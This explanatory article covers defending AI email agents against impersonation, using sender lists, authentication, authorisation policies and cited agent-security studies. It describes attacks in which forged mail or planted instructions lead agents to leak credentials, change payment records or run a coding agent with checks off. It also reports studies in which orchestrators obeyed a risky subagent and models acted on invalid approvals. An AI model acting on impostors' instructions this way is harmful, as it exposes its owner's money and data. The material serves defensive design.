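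PraisonAI's AgentMail had a gap one step later, in how it handled the automated notices a mail service can send to an agent's software when a message arrives. The software didn't verify the signatures on these notices, so anyone who could reach it could submit a notice with any sender's address. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-57435* (2026), this bypassed lists of both approved and blocked senders until version 4.6.78. Strict authentication at the mail server would not have helped, since the false message never passed through it.

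GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026) describes two routines in AgenticMail, a mail system for agents. Both acted on incoming mail without verifying that the operator had sent it, although a third routine did verify this. One of the two could reopen the operator's session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission checks turned off and text from a stranger's email in the prompt. The software needs to check senders at a single point that all mail passes through, because if each routine has to make its own check, developers will eventually leave one out.

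### Xobni, Zoho and Nylas

Three companies have published guidance on lists for email agents. Xobni's *Trusted Senders* documents a feature of its mailboxes for agents. Zoho, which sells email services, gives general advice in *The security model for AI agent email* (2026). Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, published sample code for limiting whom an agent may write to.

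| | Xobni | Zoho | Nylas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the list controls | Whose instructions the agent follows | Whose mail can start each workflow | Where the agent can send mail |
| What an entry contains | An address | An address or a domain | A domain by default, or an address |
| When the check runs | Whenever software fetches a message | Before a workflow starts | Before a message goes out |
| Who can edit the list | The owner or the agent | Not specified | The developer, in code |
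| Mail outside the list | The agent asks the sender to verify or refers the message to a person | Stored without triggering a workflow | The software refuses to send |
| Authentication before matching | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for incoming mail | Not mentioned for incoming mail |

Xobni adds a true-or-false field to each message showing whether the sender is trusted. It also takes the sender's name from the owner's list, which is better than taking it from the message. But Xobni documents only a match on the address. If its servers don't check authentication first, a message with a forged address could be marked as trusted. The company may run such a check without mentioning it, so customers should ask.

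The Xobni agent can also add senders to the list with its own tool, so an impostor who deceives it once may be able to get his address added. Because Xobni recalculates the field every time, his earlier mail would then count as trusted too. The recalculation also helps when an owner removes a stale entry, because that sender's old mail immediately stops counting as trusted. The owner's address is always on the list, so it is the most useful one to forge.

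Zoho recommends a separate list for each workflow, which limits what an impostor gains from any one entry. A finance agent that approves payments would act only on mail from certain internal addresses, while a support agent could accept mail from known customers' domains. But a domain entry admits everyone at the company, and an entry for a webmail provider admits practically anyone. Zoho mentions SPF, DKIM and DMARC only to point out that they can't show whether an authorised agent sent a message. It also expects fixed lists to be replaced by systems that adjust trust in real time, and those would bring back the trust score that a patient impostor can raise.

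A recipient list, the kind Nylas describes, protects against a different harm, the agent sending information to an impostor. It works without authentication. If an impostor forges Marta's real address and the agent replies to that address, the reply goes to Marta. To get an answer, the impostor has to use an address he controls, which the list can block. Such a list would have stopped Pinchy from sending credentials to the false Dan, unless someone had put Gmail's domain on it. But it can't stop the Norvale request, which requires no outgoing email. The agent changes a supplier record, and the firm's own payment system later sends the money to the thief. Only a check on the sender or on the change itself can prevent that.

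Nylas's sample code rejects the whole message if any recipient, including anyone cc'd or bcc'd, is outside the approved domains. The check runs in the developer's own application, where the model can't skip it. Nylas suggests a trial of at least 14 days in which the agent chooses recipients but sends nothing, to catch mail addressed to the wrong person at an approved domain. For replies, it recommends taking the recipients from the original message's From and Reply-To fields instead of from the model. This stops hidden instructions from adding an address, but the domain check is still needed because an impostor's message already has his own address in those fields.

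### Checking a sender step by step

A sound check for an email agent has two steps that run on every message and two rules for maintaining the list.

1. The software reads the authentication result recorded by the firm's own mail server and requires a DMARC pass for the domain in the From line.
2. It extracts the address from that line and compares all of it with the list, ignoring only capital letters.
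3. Only the owner can change the list, through an application with its own login that neither the agent nor an email can operate.
4. Every entry has an expiry date, and it lapses unless somebody confirms that the address still belongs to the same person.

If the software requires a sender to both pass authentication and match the approved list, the order of the two checks doesn't change the result. Authentication should still come first, because a match means little until the server has confirmed the domain, and other parts of the software may act on a "listed sender" label as soon as it appears.

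The agent's software also needs to read the From line carefully, because the server might authenticate one address while the software reads another from the same line. CERT/CC's *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (2025), a warning from a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, describes how attackers can exploit ambiguous headers to get forged mail past SPF, DKIM and DMARC. If the From line contains more than one address, or the software can't parse it cleanly, the software should hold the message.

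Suppose the firm's list contains Marta Lind's full address, her name as a label, the phone number from Norvale's contract and the date someone last confirmed the entry. When the bank-details request arrives from a webmail account in her name, it passes the first step but fails the second because the address isn't on the list. The agent can still summarise the message, but it can't change the supplier record. The software can add a warning that an unlisted address is using a listed person's name, which would be a stronger reason for suspicion than an unknown name.

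If the sender forges Norvale's domain, the message fails at the first step, so the software never looks for the address. If the message comes from Marta's real mailbox, it passes both steps, so the software should still hold the change while somebody calls the number on the list.

If the email also says that Marta has a new phone number, the third rule lets the agent tell the owner but not save the number, so the call goes to the old one. If Marta left Norvale last year and her successor now receives her mail, the fourth rule prompts somebody to find out.

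### What lists cost

An approved-sender list won't include a new customer or a new employee at an existing supplier, even if their first email is urgent and passes every authentication check. The software can't distinguish these people from an impostor writing for the first time, so a person has to decide whether to trust them. The agent can shorten the delay by showing that person the sender's full address, the authentication result and any listed contact at the same company who could vouch for the sender.

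A genuine change of address looks just like an attack. If Marta moves to a new address, the firm can check by writing to the old one or calling the number on file. If Norvale has closed the old mailbox and her phone number has changed too, someone has to find Norvale's main number in an older contract. Approving Norvale's whole domain would avoid some of this work, but then email from any Norvale mailbox would pass, whether it came from an employee or a thief using the account.

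The authentication step also excludes some honest senders, because mail from a domain without a DMARC record can't pass it. The firm can ask regular suppliers to publish a record and use their SPF or DKIM results until they do.

The work of maintaining an approved-sender list depends mostly on how often new people write to the agent. A firm with 300 suppliers, a fifth of whom change their contact each year, needs about 60 edits a year, or roughly one a week. A support desk that hears from 40 new customers a day would need 40 approvals a day, and whoever handled them would soon stop looking closely. (These figures are invented.) Permanent identifiers add a small problem on chat platforms, because errors in an 18-digit number are hard to spot. The list can show a name beside each number, as long as the software checks only the number.

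Nylas concedes that a fixed list would block legitimate mail from a sales agent that writes to any prospect. For such an agent, it recommends dropping the domain check and relying on limits on the number of messages, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients. Its suggested starting limit of 50 messages an hour would contain a runaway agent but would not stop a single reply that sends a customer file to the wrong person.

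An agent that answers strangers doesn't need a sender list if it has nothing sensitive to give them. Zoho suggests dividing work by role, with a triage agent that can read and classify mail and open tickets but can't send or delete anything. A firm could let the triage agent read all mail and have a separate agent, with access to supplier records, act only on requests from listed senders. The second agent must not treat a ticket as coming from a colleague, because a stranger may have written its text. So the ticket has to include the original sender's address and authentication result, and the software has to check those against the list again.

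## What a verified sender may request

Suppose Marta Lind passes every check. Her message authenticates, her address is on the firm's list, and somebody confirmed the entry last week. If she asks the agent for the firm's payroll file, the agent should still refuse. The checks show that the message comes from Norvale, but Norvale has no reason to see the firm's salaries.

Security engineers use the term authorisation for deciding what an identified party may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls authentication "necessary but insufficient" and treats a model's choice of action as a proposal for other software to accept or reject. According to *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), that software should use three inputs:

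$$\text{decision} = f(\text{verified identity},\ \text{policy},\ \text{action})$$

The owner's policy determines what a verified sender may request. Neither a good excuse for wanting the payroll file nor the model's opinion of the sender can change that. In the study's tests, models from Qwen and Mistral accepted claims about identity without granting any extra access. Accepting such a claim is harmless unless software copies the model's opinion into the agent's notes. The study therefore recommends storing who vouched for each role, how strong the evidence was and when it expires in fields that the model can't write to.

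*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, describes authority with six fields. An entry for Norvale might look like this.

| Field | Norvale's entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | Norvale Castings, writing from Marta Lind's listed address |
| Role | Supplier |
| Permissions | Ask about orders, move a delivery date, receive copies of invoices |
| Scope | Norvale's own orders and invoices |
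| Validity | Until the supply contract ends |
| Source | The supply contract |

Payroll data isn't among the permissions, so the software refuses the request even though nobody thought to forbid it.

Marta might also write that the firm's finance director has already agreed to something. Authentication shows that she made this claim, not that it is true. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, makes the same point about messages between AI agents and proposes that each claim include evidence from a log that the sending agent can't write to. In his example, an agent requesting a $120 refund on an order has to attach a record showing that a named person approved refunds of up to $200 on that order, with the approval valid for one hour. Anyone who passes the permission on can narrow it but not widen it.

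Ghosh tested the design on 712 false claims, and it accepted 10. All 10 relied on records of real events that no longer applied, so a withdrawn approval could cause the same problem. Norvale won't run such a log, but its software can get much of the benefit by looking for the director's approval in the firm's own records and ignoring the email's account of it.

### Genuine labels on bad advice

A "verified" label can do harm if it makes a model more willing to accept whatever comes with it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using TRUSTFORK, a benchmark for systems in which an orchestrator agent hands work to subagents. None of the benchmark's tasks involves email senders.

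Each of the 1,890 tasks has four subagents. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions or seeking more control. The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent, which may give the subagent's model, its price tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks the labels are false. The researchers tested eight orchestrators on up to three agent frameworks, for 16 combinations in total, and collected 27,826 valid runs.

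When another subagent's reply contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100% across the 16 combinations. These rates exclude tasks with no contradicting evidence, which made up 73.2% of tasks on one framework when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult. Acting on risky advice didn't always end in damage. Kimi K2.6 acted on it in every contradicted case on that framework but had the second-lowest harm score there.

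The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's reply in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with reversed ones. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the set of subagents also changed in the paired examples the researchers describe.

An obvious remedy is to prove that the labels are genuine. The researchers tested this and two other defences on a single orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. The table gives their harm score at the end of a run, where higher is worse.

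| Framework | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check required before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels genuine raised the harm score on every framework. Mao and colleagues explain that the proof leaves the label in place and makes it more credible. The evidence is thin, because only the OpenCode increase is large, a language model assigned the scores, and hiding the labels also raised harm on two frameworks. Across all eight of the researchers' measures, though, hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 results.

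An email agent needs to know who its senders are to do its job, but proof of a sender's identity isn't evidence that their advice is sound. If the firm's software puts "verified supplier" in front of Marta's message, the model may treat the label as a reason to do what she asks. It is safer for the software itself to use the authentication result to decide which actions are available than to let the model weigh it.

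The timing of checks probably matters here too. When all four subagents replied, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before its first action, and in 56.5% if it corrected itself afterwards. Similarly, a firm that phones Norvale after paying the new account has checked too late to stop the payment.

### What the model asks for and what the tool does

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond to evidence about a message's source, and then what a fixed check changes, in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* In their simulated tasks, an agent reads a claim, such as that someone has approved a $100 expense. It can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task has two versions that look the same to the agent, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. If a credential makes the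 model act more often in both, the model is relying more on the claim without getting better at telling whether it is true.

When a claim came with an authenticated approval from someone with delegated authority, both models requested the action more often than when it came without one. For false claims, requests rose by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 33 to 38 points for Nemotron 3 Super. For true claims, they rose by about as much.

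Evidence of identity alone had no consistent effect. Claude never acted on false claims, with or without it, and Llama 4 Maverick acted on 98.3% of them either way. Nemotron's rate on false claims fell from 50% to 0%, but its rate on true claims fell too, so it had only become less willing to act overall. It also acted on 83.3% of claims that carried irrelevant metadata, which makes its reaction to the identity label hard to interpret. An owner can't assume that adding a "verified" label will make a model more or less careful.

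Zhu and colleagues then made the tool itself check, before acting, whether the right people had signed the approval, whether it covered the action and whether it was recent enough. The table shows what happened when the approval was invalid.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

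The zeros follow from the design, since the tool refuses every invalid approval. The middle column shows that without this check, agents running on two of the models would have acted on more than half of the invalid approvals.

The check can't detect a false claim with a valid approval. In a separate test on Llama, the tool completed every such action once the attacker controlled enough signers. The researchers measure this weakness by counting the people an attacker would have to compromise:

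$$\kappa = \min_{Q} |Q|$$

Here each $Q$ is a group whose joint signature is enough. If one signature suffices, $\kappa$ is 1, and if any two of three people must sign, it is 2. At the firm, a rule that accepts a bank change on Marta's email alone has a $\kappa$ of 1, so an attacker who takes over her mailbox can defeat it. Requiring a finance colleague's signature as well raises $\kappa$ to 2 only if the colleague checks with Norvale by phone instead of relying on the email.

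Stricter rules may also stop legitimate work. When the rule required two of three signers, Claude requested the action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true.

### Rules that control the agent's tools

Under mandatory access control, software checks each use of a tool against rules that the agent can neither change nor waive. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, SEAgent. It labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much damage it could do, and whether its results are private and whether they are trustworthy. During a task, SEAgent records which tools passed information to the agent and compares that sequence with its rules. Depending on the rule, it allows the action, denies it or asks the user.

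One of the published rules stops the agent from sending any email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. If Marta talked the agent into opening the payroll file, the software would block the reply whether or not the model trusted her. As written, the rule would also stop the agent from emailing the payroll department, but an owner can add a condition on the recipient's domain.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents against planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On a set of everyday tasks, Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent made the correct tool call slightly less often on average than the undefended agent, 68.29% of the time compared with 72.97%. The drop was larger on tasks that needed two tools, from 74.39% to 50.00%.

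The firm would have to change some of SEAgent's defaults. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, which is a bad policy for requests from outsiders. It also denies any moderately or highly sensitive change after the agent has read unfiltered outside content. If the firm labelled its inbox as unfiltered outside content, a supplier might never be able to move a delivery date by email, so "ask" would be a better setting than "deny". SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases but not individual senders, so Marta's mail and a stranger's would get the same label unless the firm gave the agent separate tools for reading each.

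### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each data value instead, and anything the software computes from that value inherits its label. The account number in the Norvale email starts out untrusted and stays untrusted in the agent's summary, in a ticket and in a draft update to the supplier record. The tool that changes bank details accepts only trusted values, so it rejects the update.

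Applied strictly, this would make an email agent almost useless, because nearly everything it works with comes from outside. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, therefore allow a program to endorse a value, which means deliberately relabelling it as trusted. In their example, the agent must answer an email. A model in a separate conversation reads the email and picks a category from a short fixed list. The program endorses the category and uses it as the subject of the reply. A hostile sender can influence which category the model picks but can't insert any words. With $n$ categories, the sender controls at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, or three bits if there are eight.

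By the same reasoning, the firm could endorse a delivery date from Marta's email if the date has to be one of the 22 working days in the next month, a choice that carries about 4.5 bits. It could not endorse an account number this way, because any number is possible. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing a value as trusted can't turn secret data into public data, so the firm can endorse the date without weakening its protection of secrets.

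Garby and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the runs. CaMeL, an earlier design with similar checks, completed 66.7% with its checks off and 37.5% with them on. Endorsement accounts for part of the advantage. Without it, their agent's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% on MiMo-v2.5. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so only the agent's lead over CaMeL with its checks on is convincing.

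Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. The agent had endorsed the contents, as the task required. Without the endorsement, the software blocked both the attack and the legitimate version of the task. The bank-details fraud follows the same pattern, and no label can show whether an endorsed instruction is true.

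### Permissions for one firm

The table shows one possible policy for the firm's agent. Before the agent applies it, the software checks the sender's authenticated address against the list. A message that fails this check belongs in the last column, whatever sender name it displays.

| Request | Owner, through the logged-in application | Listed finance colleague | Listed supplier | Everyone else |
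|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move a delivery date | Yes | Yes | Own orders, within the next month | No |
| Send a copy of an invoice | Yes | Yes | Own invoices, to the listed address | No |
| Pay an approved invoice to the account on file | Yes | Up to a limit, then human approval | No | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Human approval after a call | Human approval after a call | Human approval after a call | No |
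| Send payroll data | Human approval | Human approval | No | No |
| Change the list or this policy | Yes | No | No | No |

The software refuses any request that isn't in the table. Even the owner needs a second person to approve a change of bank details, because the owner may be passing on a false email in good faith. The colleague's column allows less than an agent might if it used its own judgement. In *ClawSafety*, the agents disclosed most to team leads and direct managers.

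A payment limit has to cover the total paid as well as each payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking both against the organisation's record of who may do what, and reserving the amount before paying, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the last of the allowance. A running total would have helped the agents in *SEA* that paid ¥50 and then thousands.

People don't always write good policies, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote rules in advance with participants who approved an agent's actions one at a time. In its first sample of 94 people, written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the user wanted) than individual approvals did. A firm's administrator may take more care than a study participant, but a hastily written table could be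 worse than no table. Refusing by default limits the damage, because if the administrator forgets a row, the agent refuses a legitimate request instead of leaking information.

### Whether people read what they approve

The policy relies on human approval for the most dangerous requests, and people often approve without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, since they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do.

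People may not read carefully even when they see each prompt. In the study of written policies, participants who approved actions one at a time approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts. Participants whose own rules sent actions to them for approval accepted 66.8%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the rules had filtered which actions they saw. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

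The usual response is to ask people less often and give them more information when they decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking a request to the earlier actions it builds on and showing their combined effect, which would help when a payment is the fifth small one to the same stranger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that batch related actions into a single decision. Batching suits delivery dates, but a changed bank account would be easy to miss in a batch of twenty. SEAgent's prompt also lets the user permanently allow the same pattern, and the firm should remove that option for anything involving money.

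The rows that require approval describe rare events, so the firm can keep the number of approvals low and somebody will have time to phone about each change of bank details. The approval form can then ask for the number dialled, the name of the person who answered and the last four digits of the account that person read out, so an employee can't complete it just by clicking through. The software can compare the number with the supplier file and the digits with the request.
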